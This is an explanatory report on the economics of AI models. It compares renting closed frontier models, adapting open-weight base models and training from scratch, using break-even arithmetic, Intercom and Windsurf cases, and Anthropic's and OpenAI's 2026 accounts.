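# Whether firms gain by building on others' open-weight base models instead of training frontier systems

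## The AI stack and the choice between renting, adapting and training a model

Companies that sell generative AI products, such as coding assistants or software that drafts contracts, need a large language model. The simplest option is to rent one, which means sending text to a model that someone else runs and paying for the reply. A company can also adapt an open-weight model by training it further for its own product. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the "weights") of such a model. The third option is to train a model from scratch, which few companies can afford.

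Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other frontier developers mostly keep theirs closed, meaning the weights stay on the developer's servers, and sell access to recoup the cost of building them (Fortune, 2026). Whether a product company does better by paying these developers or by building on an open-weight model depends partly on how money moves through the industry.

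### Who pays whom

Economists describe AI as a supply chain or "stack" of layers. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) lists five: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. To trace where the money goes, it helps to leave out data tools and treat adaptation as a separate layer. From the bottom up, the layers are then chips, data centres and hosting, base models, adaptation, applications, and end users.

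Payments run down the stack. A user pays the application company a subscription or a charge for use. The application company pays a model developer by the token, the unit of text (often part of a word) that models read and write. The developer pays a host, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud business, for computing. The host buys chips, mainly from Nvidia, which pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for Cursor, a coding assistant. The application company pays about $60 of that to the model developer, which pays about $30 to a host. That leaves the application company with about $40 and the other two with about $30 each.

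Adaptation usually involves more than one company. The adapting firm further trains someone else's base model for its own product, and pays both its own researchers and a host that supplies the computing. The base-model supplier, which trained the model and released the weights, often gets nothing. In the $100 example, an application company could capture the developer's $30 by running an open-weight model instead. If the model needed the same computing and customers noticed no difference, the company would pay the host $30 and keep $70, less the cost of adaptation.

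Across the whole industry, data-centre operators take a much larger share of spending than in the $100 example. The research group Exponential View estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026, its founder Azeem Azhar said in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*. In *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, the economist Brad DeLong uses the group's figures for the first quarter of 2026 to split $30 billion of spending into $22.5 billion for data-centre operators, $5 billion for model developers and $2.5 billion for application companies, after each has paid the layers below. The split is rough, since Azhar puts the developers' share at 11% and DeLong's figures put it at about 17%. The operators' share is larger than in the $100 example partly because the estimate also counts what developers spend on computing to train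 new models.

None of these shares is profit. Hosts must still pay for their chips. By DeLong's account, buyers paid Nvidia $81.6 billion and other chip designers about $15 billion in that quarter. Together, that is more than three times what customers spent on AI. The cloud companies cover the difference from their other earnings and, increasingly, from outside capital.

A single company can work in several layers of the stack. Frost and colleagues divide the stack into five layers and find that the large listed American AI firms worked in two of them on average in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to the public and also sells model access to companies whose products compete with ChatGPT, so a firm that rents a model may be renting it from a competitor.

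### How a model is made, and which costs grow with use

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text and an algorithm adjusts its parameters whenever it predicts badly. MIT Sloan describes datasets of trillions of tokens and processors that run continuously for months. The result is a general model that another firm can use as a base model, the starting point for its own training.

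Continued pretraining repeats the procedure on a large amount of text or code from one field, such as court judgments, and mainly changes what the model knows. Post-training shapes how the model does tasks. Developers show it worked examples, then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Software tests can score code automatically, but a lawyer or another model has to grade a legal memo, which is slower and easier to get wrong.

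The resources needed to adapt a model vary widely. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, can fit a model to a specialised task in hours on a single high-end chip, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Reinforcement learning on long tasks with a very large model needs far more machines and staff. Some firms change no weights and work only on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, files and instructions.

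All the training stages are one-off costs for a given model, the same whether it serves ten customers or ten million. They are also largely sunk, because a developer cannot get the money back if nobody wants the result. Jamison and Yu (2026) make this point about base models in *Competing for the Future of AI*. However, a developer that wants to stay competitive must soon pay again for the next model.

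The cost of serving a model grows with use because each token takes computing. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that quality-adjusted model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Bills can still rise because AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, use far more tokens. Business Engineer gives about 3,400 tokens for a conversation about code and about 4.2 million for a coding task done by an agent. Serving costs directly reduce a product company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.

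The basic trade between renting and adapting fits in one line. If adaptation costs A, a rented model costs p per million tokens and the adapted model costs c per million tokens to run, then adapting pays for itself after

T = A / (p − c)

million tokens. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, compare a price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, with $1.15 for the open-weight MiniMax M2.5. At that gap, a firm that spent a hypothetical $5 million on adaptation would break even after about 210 billion output tokens. The sum flatters adaptation in several ways. It assumes that both models do the job equally well with the same number of tokens, that the adapted version costs no more to host than the standard one, and that the firm reaches the total before a better model makes its own look dated.

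### The options for a product company

In practice a firm has five choices, and it can combine them.

| Option | Main cost | Control | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent one closed model | A price per token, set by the developer | Little beyond instructions and harness | Days |
| Route between several models | Prices per token, plus testing each model | Freedom to move work between suppliers | Weeks |
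| Host an open-weight model unchanged | Computing, plus upkeep if self-hosted | Choice of where data goes and when to upgrade | Days with a specialist host, longer on own machines |
| Adapt an open-weight model | A one-off training bill, then computing | The firm's own version of the weights | Hours for a light adjustment, months for a deep one |
| Train from scratch | A very large one-off bill, then computing | Everything, including the training data | Many months at least |

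Renting gives a firm the newest capabilities with almost no preparation, but makes it dependent on the provider. AI Central lists usage limits, unannounced price changes and the retirement of a model at 60 days' notice as risks that a firm avoids by running its own copy. The firm must then handle the integration, debugging and upkeep that the provider would otherwise do, which Jamison and Yu weigh against the benefits of openness.

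Routing means sending each request to whichever model suits it, such as easy work to cheap models and hard work to expensive ones. People disagree about how freely firms can do this. Garicano and Saa-Requejo call switching providers "a configuration change", which is technically true, but researchers at MIT FutureTech were surprised to find, in *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, that older models often keep their users after newer ones arrive, even on OpenRouter, where swapping is very easy. One explanation, from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, is that a team gradually learns a model's strengths and failures, and not all of that knowledge carries over to another model family. Switching is probably harder for a firm that has adapted a model, since it may have to repeat its training as well as its testing.

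A firm rarely needs its own machines to run an open-weight model. Martin Alderson writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that dozens of companies will run such models for customers, generally at under 10% of the price per token of frontier models. The largest open-weight models are awkward for a firm to run itself. For example, the weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes.

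The licence determines what a firm may do with the weights. The common permissive licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, allow commercial use, modification and resale if the firm keeps the required notices. AI Central reports that Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all use Apache 2.0, while Meta's Llama has its own licence. Other suppliers attach conditions for big users. Moonshot's licence for its earlier Kimi K2, quoted in Willison (2026), required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Interconnected, a newsletter, reports that a company with over $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it can resell K3 as a cloud service.

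A hosting platform can also add its own terms. Databricks forbids customers who use Kimi models on its platform from using them to build competing products, including by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Open-weight releases also usually leave out the training data and code, so a firm adapting one cannot check what the model was trained on or judge what copyright claims might follow.

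### Creating value and keeping it

A technology can be very useful and still earn its maker little. Value capture is the share of a technology's value that a firm keeps as profit. In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why innovating firms so often earn poor returns while imitators, customers and others in the industry benefit.

Teece's answer depends largely on how easily others can copy the innovation and on who owns the complementary assets, which are the other things a business needs to sell it, such as manufacturing, distribution or after-sales service. If patents or secrecy keep imitators out, the innovator has time to build or hire these assets. If copying is easy, profit tends to go to whoever controls the specialised, hard-to-obtain assets. Assets that anyone can buy give no such advantage.

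Teece's revised version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, opens with the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training, support and servicing that EMI could not easily provide, and competitors could take the machine apart and copy its essential features. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had the service operations. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. In 1979, the year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, the failing scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company. Garicano and Saa-Requejo attribute EMI's failure to its decision to reinvest all its scanner revenue in staying ahead. Both explanations may be true, but they imply different dangers for a frontier developer, which may lack the right complements or may never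 be able to stop spending.

A firm that adapts an open-weight model gets no edge from the base model, because its rivals can download the same one. It can keep its adapted weights secret, but a competitor with similar data can repeat the work. Its remaining advantages are its customers, data and distribution. Teece (2018) made much the same point about open-source deep learning in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, arguing that a firm needs good data and a distinct product to profit from tools that everyone has.

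Economists who apply the framework to AI disagree about what it predicts. Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT, thinks that models are hard to protect and easy to learn from, and expects value to spread to the many firms that hold scarce complements. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) predicts an oligopoly and suggests wider access to complementary assets as a remedy. Teece expected complements to matter less before an industry settles on a dominant design, and it is not obvious that AI has settled on one.

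### Three answers, and where they part

One view is that firms gain by adapting open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories include Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, argues that organisations can own the value they create with these models and avoid paying frontier prices for every task. A second view is that frontier developers keep the best profits because, as Nathan Lambert predicts in the newsletter Interconnects, people who rely on AI for demanding work will go on paying a large premium for the strongest model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo instead expect the gains to go to chipmakers and other hardware suppliers, and to the organisations that use AI, rather than to model developers.

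These views partly overlap. Lambert also expects the open-weight economy to be worth more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, with the money spread over many companies. Nvidia sells more chips if open-weight models spread AI more widely, no matter who profits from the applications.

Lambert disagrees most clearly with Garicano and Saa-Requejo about the importance of the capability gap, meaning how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Lambert's argument holds only if the gap matters for work that customers pay well for, while Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that a slightly better model changes little in most organisations. The argument for adapting a model also holds only if training on a firm's own data adds something that the next general model will not soon match. Even then, a lower model bill raises profits only if competition does not force the firm to pass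 the saving on to customers and hosts do not absorb it through higher charges. A firm that adapts a base model without paying its supplier also depends on that supplier having another reason to train the next one.

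## The case that adapting an open model pays better

Companies that adapt open-weight models argue that they can skip pretraining, the most expensive stage of making a model, because the base model's supplier has already paid for it. They can then spend their money on the part that customers notice, training the model on data that competitors lack. The adapted model also costs less to run than a rented frontier model, and no supplier can take back the weights once a company has its own copy.

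### The argument from the people who make it

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has moved from renting models to adapting them. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, calls pretraining "kind of a commodity now" in VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*. The venture capital firm Heavybit argues in *The Base Layer Will Be Open* (2026) that a company training from scratch pays to teach a model basic reasoning and tool use again, while one renting a frontier model pays for abilities, such as physics or biology, that a coding assistant doesn't need. Post-training an open-weight model, it says, devotes the computing to the task the company sells.

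Many tasks are also too easy to need a frontier model. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, compares using one for everything to "chartering a jet to cross the street". According to the podcast Chain of Thought, Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on one such task, summarisation, with a GPT model, and saved almost all of that by switching to an adapted Qwen model with only 14 billion parameters.

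Savings like that depend on a small model being good enough. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was roughly 90% cheaper. A firm that needs a larger open-weight model may therefore save much less than the headline comparisons suggest.

The adapting firms emphasize their data most. "You need proprietary data," McCabe told VentureBeat. Intercom's AI agent, Fin, resolves 2 million customer queries a week, which gives the company a large record of which answers worked. Other firms build practice environments, where a model can attempt versions of real tasks many times and get a score. Intercom reports that when its adapted model, Apex 1.0, replaced Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0, the share of conversations resolved for one large gaming customer rose from 68% to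 75%. Intercom chose which customer's results to publish, and Sonnet 4.0 was an old model by then, though VentureBeat reports that Apex also beat newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The hedge fund Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported a similar result in finance after training the open-weight Qwen3-235B on the judgments of Bridgewater's investors. They say it was 84.7% accurate on financial documents, against 78.2% for the best frontier model, and cost nearly 14 times less to run. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat* points out that both companies have a stake in the result, and that OpenAI or Anthropic could buy or generate similar data for their next models.

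Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, is more concerned with control. In a July 2026 LinkedIn post, he argued that closed providers gain "immense leverage" over customers who connect models to their internal information, because the providers can see how those businesses work. He writes that a firm won't capture the growth from frontier AI it doesn't control. He proposes that firms keep their data in open systems and continually retrain open models on their own work.

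Mistral sells tools for doing this. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers 'immense leverage'* also notes that Mensch offered no evidence for his most serious charge, that providers use what they learn about customers to decide which ones to compete with. Mensch admits that the programme would mean rebuilding a company's whole IT system, a large cost to weigh against the control the company would gain.

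The open weights letter of 24 July 2026, which Nvidia published with 25 signatories including Mistral, combines the arguments about cost and control. The signatories write that organisations do not want to depend on a single provider or lose the knowledge they build up over time. They recommend "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" rather than giving up frontier models. The letter is weak evidence about profits because it contains no figures. Its main purpose was political. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft led the effort to discourage the US government from restricting open-weight models, and 235 companies had signed by 2 August.

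The signatories also have different reasons for wanting open-weight models to spread. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts Nvidia's interest in selling chips with the cheaper models that companies such as Replit, a coding platform, would get. OpenAI signed the longer version of the letter, and Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open-weight models but disputed the letter's claims about their security benefits.

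### When adaptation breaks even

The basic break-even calculation counts tokens and leaves out any difference in quality and the limited life of an adapted model. A rule that allows for both is that adapting pays when

(p − c) × N + Q > A

where p and c are now the costs of a task with the rented and the adapted model, N is the number of tasks the firm does before it replaces the adapted model, Q is the money value of better results (negative if they are worse), and A is again the cost of adaptation, including staff and testing.

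The rule uses the cost of a task because token prices can mislead. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) makes this point about agents, which sometimes fail and start again. For example, a model whose tokens cost a fifth as much saves only 40% if it needs three times as many to finish the task.

Suppose a firm does a million tasks a month. Each task costs $0.50 with a rented model and $0.20 with an adapted one. Adaptation costs $3 million, and the two models do equally good work. These numbers are invented. The firm saves $300,000 a month, so it recovers the adaptation cost after ten months.

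| Case | Saving per task | Tasks before replacement | Total saving | Result after paying for adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adapted model lasts a year | $0.30 | 12 million | $3.6 million | Gain of $0.6 million |
| It lasts only six months | $0.30 | 6 million | $1.8 million | Loss of $1.2 million |
| It lasts a year, but the rented price falls by 40% at the start | $0.10 | 12 million | $1.2 million | Loss of $1.8 million |
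| It lasts a year and the firm has ten times the work | $0.30 | 120 million | $36 million | Gain of $33 million |

Quality matters about as much as price here. If the adapted model failed on 5% more of the tasks and each failure cost the firm $1, the $0.6 million gain in the one-year case would disappear.

Volume matters most, because adaptation is a one-off cost. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, that adapting becomes worth considering once a company has a decent amount of traffic, data from its users and a reason to care about the cost of each sale. The expense platform Ramp seems to be near that point. In *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, Constantin (2026) quotes its co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, as saying that training a model "made absolutely no sense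 a year ago" but now makes much more. Constantin also reports that the customer-service company Decagon sends 80% of customer queries to its own models.

The risk that rented models will get cheaper is real. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%, as it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The models had launched only three weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). In August OpenAI also cut the price of Sol, its top model, by 20% for input and a third for output. This promotion was to last until at least 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

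In the invented example, an 80% cut would lower the rented price to $0.10 a task, half the cost of running the adapted model. The firm would do best to drop its own model and rent again. Luna is not OpenAI's strongest model, but adapted models mostly do narrow work that does not need the strongest model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, OpenAI claims that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier and charges about six cents for a task that cost a dollar on them. A firm that compares its adapted model only with the most expensive rented one will overestimate the saving.

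If the price of renting a model falls before a firm has paid to adapt an open one, that may be a good reason not to start. If it falls afterwards, the firm has already spent the money and should keep using the adapted model for as long as it costs less per task than the rented one, even if the project as a whole has lost money.

### Suppliers that are also competitors

A firm with a usable alternative can bargain over the rented price, which the break-even rule treats as fixed. This matters most when the supplier sells a rival product. An ordinary supplier loses business if it raises its price too far, but one with a rival product can win over some of the customers its buyer loses.

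In legal software, for example, OpenAI hired the founder of Ironclad, a contract-management company, to lead its legal business, and Anthropic released a document-review tool for lawyers. Harvey, a legal AI company, rents models from both, and its bills had grown sharply. The Chinese outlet 新智元 argues in *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026) that having its own model puts Harvey in a much stronger position to negotiate prices with these suppliers.

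An adapted model can be valuable even if the firm hardly uses it, because it limits what the firm will pay for a rented one. In another invented example, the firm earns $0.80 on each task before it pays for a model, so with no alternative it would have to accept any rented price up to $0.80. Its adapted model costs $0.20 a task to run and loses it another $0.25 in sales because the results are worse. With that model available, the firm would refuse to pay more than $0.45 a task for the rented one. If the supplier would otherwise have charged $0.75, the alternative saves $3.6 million over 12 million tasks, even if the firm never switches. If the supplier would have charged only $0.50, it saves $600,000, which does not repay $3 million spent on adaptation.

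A supplier can also refuse to sell at any price. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew almost all access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet from Windsurf, a coding assistant, days after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it for $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Windsurf had less than a week's notice and said it had been willing to pay for the capacity it needed. Other companies that hosted the models could not supply enough to make up the shortfall. Constantin writes that Mensch cited this case, although The Next Web's earlier article on Mensch's post seems to offer it as its own example.

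Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the reported purchase was the main reason. Kaplan thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to supply Claude to OpenAI, and added that computing capacity was scarce. Anthropic was also selling Claude Code, which competed directly with Windsurf. The case shows that a supplier may cut off a paying customer for competitive reasons. It does not support Mensch's claim that suppliers use customers' data against them, because Kaplan's explanation did not involve Windsurf's data.

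An adapted model may not have saved Windsurf much trouble, because its users wanted Claude and an alternative helps only if customers will accept it. Windsurf immediately responded by offering another rented model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a discount. After the AI company Cognition bought Windsurf, it could offer Anthropic's models again, according to davidsj's *Gloves off, knives out*. But firms that rent models still risk losing access to them. In September 2026 OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor after SpaceX bought the company.

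Governments can also interrupt access. In June 2026 the US government effectively forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for a time. Nolan (2026), in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, reports that the withdrawal made Mistral's offer more attractive in Europe. However, Forlini reports that in the following month the Trump administration was considering banning Chinese open-weight models. A ban could stop firms from selling products built on copies they had already downloaded, though it would not delete those copies.

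A further problem with the bargaining argument is that a firm can bargain without adapting a model, by threatening to move to another closed model or to an unmodified open-weight one. It may not even have to make the threat. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price", and OpenAI's July price cuts went to every customer, including those with no alternative ready. So firms that pay for adaptation may help to lower prices for competitors that rent. Having its own model is worth more to a firm when the supplier negotiates prices customer by customer, or when no other rented model is good enough.

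### Staff, repeated training and rivals with the same base

The computing bill is only part of the cost of adapting a model. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Tanium, told Kulp that a firm must first decide which model to use, how to host it and which tasks to start with. It then has to test the model thoroughly and check the downloaded files for malware.

Specialists may cost more than any of this. Intercom's AI team grew from 6 to 60 people over three years, according to Enterprise DNA. At an assumed $300,000 per person, the team would cost $18 million a year, about six times what Intercom was spending on the summarisation task. Savings on that task alone could not justify the team. But a firm that rents its models also needs people to build the harness and test the results, so the cost of adaptation should include only the staff it employs beyond that smaller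 team.

A firm also has to repeat much of the work. Fin has already moved from Apex 1.0, which Intercom introduced in March 2026, to Apex 2.0, and reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented answers). Improvements of that size are a reason to retrain, but they also show how quickly an adapted model can become dated. Weights trained on one base generally do not carry over to another.

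The data, tests and practice environments carry over, so later rounds should cost less. In the invented example, a model that lasts six months saves $1.8 million, far less than the original $3 million cost. If the next round cost half as much, the same saving would leave the firm $300,000 ahead on that round. Repeated adaptation can therefore make sense even when the first model loses money, provided the firm stays in business long enough and the price of renting a model does not fall too far.

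Because rivals can start from the same base, Intercom's lead depends on its customer records. Those records protect it well against a new company, but less well against an established competitor with millions of conversations of its own. Intercom also cannot train Fin on all of these records. It automatically excludes customers in its European and Australian hosting regions, customers who have signed agreements covering US health data, and customers who have previously opted out.

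## The case that frontier developers keep the profit

Most of the savings reported by firms that adapt open-weight models come from narrow, repetitive work, such as summarising conversations or answering routine customer queries. Frontier developers can lose that work and still profit if customers pay most for the hardest tasks and only the strongest models do those tasks reliably. That income would then pay for the research that keeps the developers ahead.

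### Why a small lead can be worth a lot

A small difference in accuracy between two models matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one model gets 99.5% of its steps right, another gets 99% right, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The better model would complete a ten-step task about 95% of the time, and the other about 90%. On a hundred-step task, their success rates would fall to about 61% and 37%.

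Suppose the hundred-step task is worth $200 to the customer when it succeeds, and a failure costs $100 of an engineer's time. An attempt is then worth about $82 on average with the better model and about $10 with the other, so the customer would pay up to $72 more per attempt for the better model. If the same work were split into ten short tasks, each with a tenth of the value and a tenth of the cost of failure, the better model would be worth only about $14 more in total.

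The example exaggerates the better model's advantage, because real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes. A customer who can check results automatically can also narrow the gap cheaply by running the weaker model twice and keeping whichever attempt passes the tests. This would succeed about 60% of the time, almost as often as one attempt by the better model. Frontier developers are more likely to keep their premium on long work that is hard to check, or where a second attempt is impossible because the agent has already sent the email or changed the live database.

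A lead can also help pay for the next one, because a developer with more revenue can buy more computing and hire more researchers. It may also learn from its customers. Google's search engine improved this way, as more searches led to better results, which attracted more searches. Garicano and Saa-Requejo raise this precedent against their own view, but doubt that it applies to most uses of AI. The data that would improve a model is usually on the customer's servers, and contracts often bar the developer from training on it. Google also had a much bigger advantage in scale over Microsoft than frontier developers have over open-weight models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that developers may learn from customers in this way in some areas, possibly including coding.

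### Lambert's two growth paths

Nathan Lambert wants open models to succeed but thinks closed ones are more likely to pull further ahead. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, written when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were current, Lambert argues that closed models are moving into long, specialised tasks in fields such as law and healthcare, while open models have their best prospects in cheap, fast, repetitive work.

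Part of the argument is that training data has become harder for developers of open models to get. They could learn a lot about coding from public code, but the material for training a model on legal or medical work is mostly private. Distillation has also become harder. For training an agent, a stronger model's answers are now less valuable than the practice environments and their prompts, which a frontier developer never has to show anyone.

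Lambert also thinks that progress at the frontier now comes from many small and medium-sized improvements, which favours organisations with the resources to work on all of them at once. A closed developer can also design the whole product together, from the chips and the software that runs the model to the tools and interface the customer uses, while an open-weight model has to work with many different machines and tools. This helps explain why a firm might prefer Claude Code to an open-weight model with a similar benchmark score.

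The other half of the argument is much more favorable to open models. Lambert sees large unmet demand from companies that want small, reliable models for routine jobs, and suggests that such models can be 10 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the best closed ones. One small model could carry a set of LoRA adapters, each for a different internal task. A closed agent could then call this open model as a tool for any step it repeats tens or hundreds of times.

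Both kinds of developer could gain from that, but an agent that passes half its steps to a small model needs fewer frontier tokens for each job. The frontier developer gains only if cheaper jobs lead customers to order many more of them, or if it can charge more for the difficult steps that remain.

A weakness in Lambert's forecast, which Lambert partly admits, is that bigger budgets should already have widened the gap between open and closed models. Lambert estimates that open models have stayed 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones despite far smaller budgets, and is "bewildered" that the gap isn't bigger. Lambert has reasons to think that this time is different, but also says that public benchmarks miss many of the most impressive recent improvements, which makes the claim difficult to check.

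### AI that speeds up AI research

A frontier developer's lead would probably grow faster if models did much of the research. The developer with the best model could use it to build a better one, and firms with weaker models would gain less from doing the same. Garicano and Saa-Requejo call this the extreme case of the learning curve.

Anthropic's plans seem to depend on using AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's IPO prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" in this way, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic now warns that it may "imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic lists this as a risk to investors, not as a promise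 of higher profits.

Faster research may not make any one developer richer. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all speed up together, their lead over open-weight models will grow, but none will gain a lead over the others, and competition among them could still push prices down. Customers who need a model for difficult work are often choosing between closed models. A developer may also have to slow its research. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic is considering human approval for some research tasks that its models now do automatically.

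### Anthropic's accounts

The best financial evidence for the frontier view comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 November. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, about 12 times that of a year earlier and slightly above the $16.8 billion Anthropic had told investors in October. Yet Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

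An operating loss means that revenue did not cover the costs of running the business, including staff, computing and research. Anthropic also reports an "adjusted" result, which excludes pay in shares and the charges for matching employees' donations to charity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). On that measure, Anthropic made about $2.5 billion.

The donation charges were $2.0 billion and involved no cash, so most of the remaining difference, roughly $1.1 billion, must be share-based pay. It is fairly reasonable to leave out the donations, because they have little to do with selling AI. Share-based pay is harder to leave out. It uses no cash, but researchers would want more money if they got no shares, and issuing shares leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

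Both measures include the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent renting computing on short-term contracts, which it mainly blames for the loss. Short-term computing costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. If it had cost half as much, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion. Half is only a guess, because Anthropic hasn't said how large the premium was.

The OpenAI figures in the table come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which relies partly on documents seen by the *Wall Street Journal*.

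| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter | $11.6 billion | Profit of $2.2 billion | 19% |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $17.0 billion | Profit of $2.5 billion | 15% |
| OpenAI, second quarter | $6.7 billion | Loss of $10.1 billion | −150% |
| OpenAI, third quarter | $10.0 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion | −109% |

The revenue figures are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it is. OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding it back brings the loss to about $13.5 billion.

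AI companies often quote a run rate instead of revenue. A run rate is recent revenue, usually for one month, scaled up to a year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts an earlier Anthropic run rate of $65 billion into about $5.4 billion a month. A fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year, and it will match the next year's revenue only if customer spending stays level. Anthropic left its run rate for 31 October blank in the November amendment. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion.

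OpenAI's figures give some reason for caution. It reported a run rate of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

### What customers are paying for

Anthropic's revenue is good evidence that businesses want frontier models. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 of them more than $10 million. Anthropic puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Open-weight models were available throughout that year at a small fraction of the price.

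Customers also pay mainly for new models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This supports the claim that customers value the latest improvements, but it also suggests that a developer has only a short time to profit from each one. Some customers may have moved to the newest version because Anthropic made it the default, so the figure doesn't prove that they would leave if Anthropic stopped improving its models.

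Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models were weaker in practice and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47%, compared with 144% the quarter before. If this explanation is right, customers do care which models are ahead, and a frontier developer has to keep up with its frontier rivals as well as stay ahead of open-weight models.

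Nolan reports that negotiated discounts and price cuts on new model versions also reduced Anthropic's revenue, by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is around 5% of second-quarter revenue, and increased use added about ten times as much as was lost. So cheap alternatives were not yet forcing Anthropic to give up most of its premium. The $600 million figure combines the effects of pressure from open-weight models and from OpenAI, which cut its own prices sharply in July.

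Anthropic's revenue has risen relative to its spending on computing. In the last quarter of 2025, the company took in about 67 cents for each dollar it spent on it. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The frontier view predicts such a rise if customers will pay more for better models than those models cost to run.

The 85% margin that Palazzolo gives in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* must leave out much of the company's computing, perhaps the part used for training. An 85% margin leaves room for only 15 cents of costs per dollar of revenue, and Anthropic spent about 48 cents per dollar on computing alone in the second quarter. An investor can therefore learn little from the figure about what remains after the company has paid for research.

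### Profit after the next model

A frontier developer keeps a profit only if its current models earn enough to pay for the next ones. Suppose its models bring in $10 billion a year and cost $4 billion to serve, and the next model costs $5 billion to make. The developer keeps $1 billion. If the model after that costs $12 billion, revenue has to double for the developer to break even, assuming serving costs also double.

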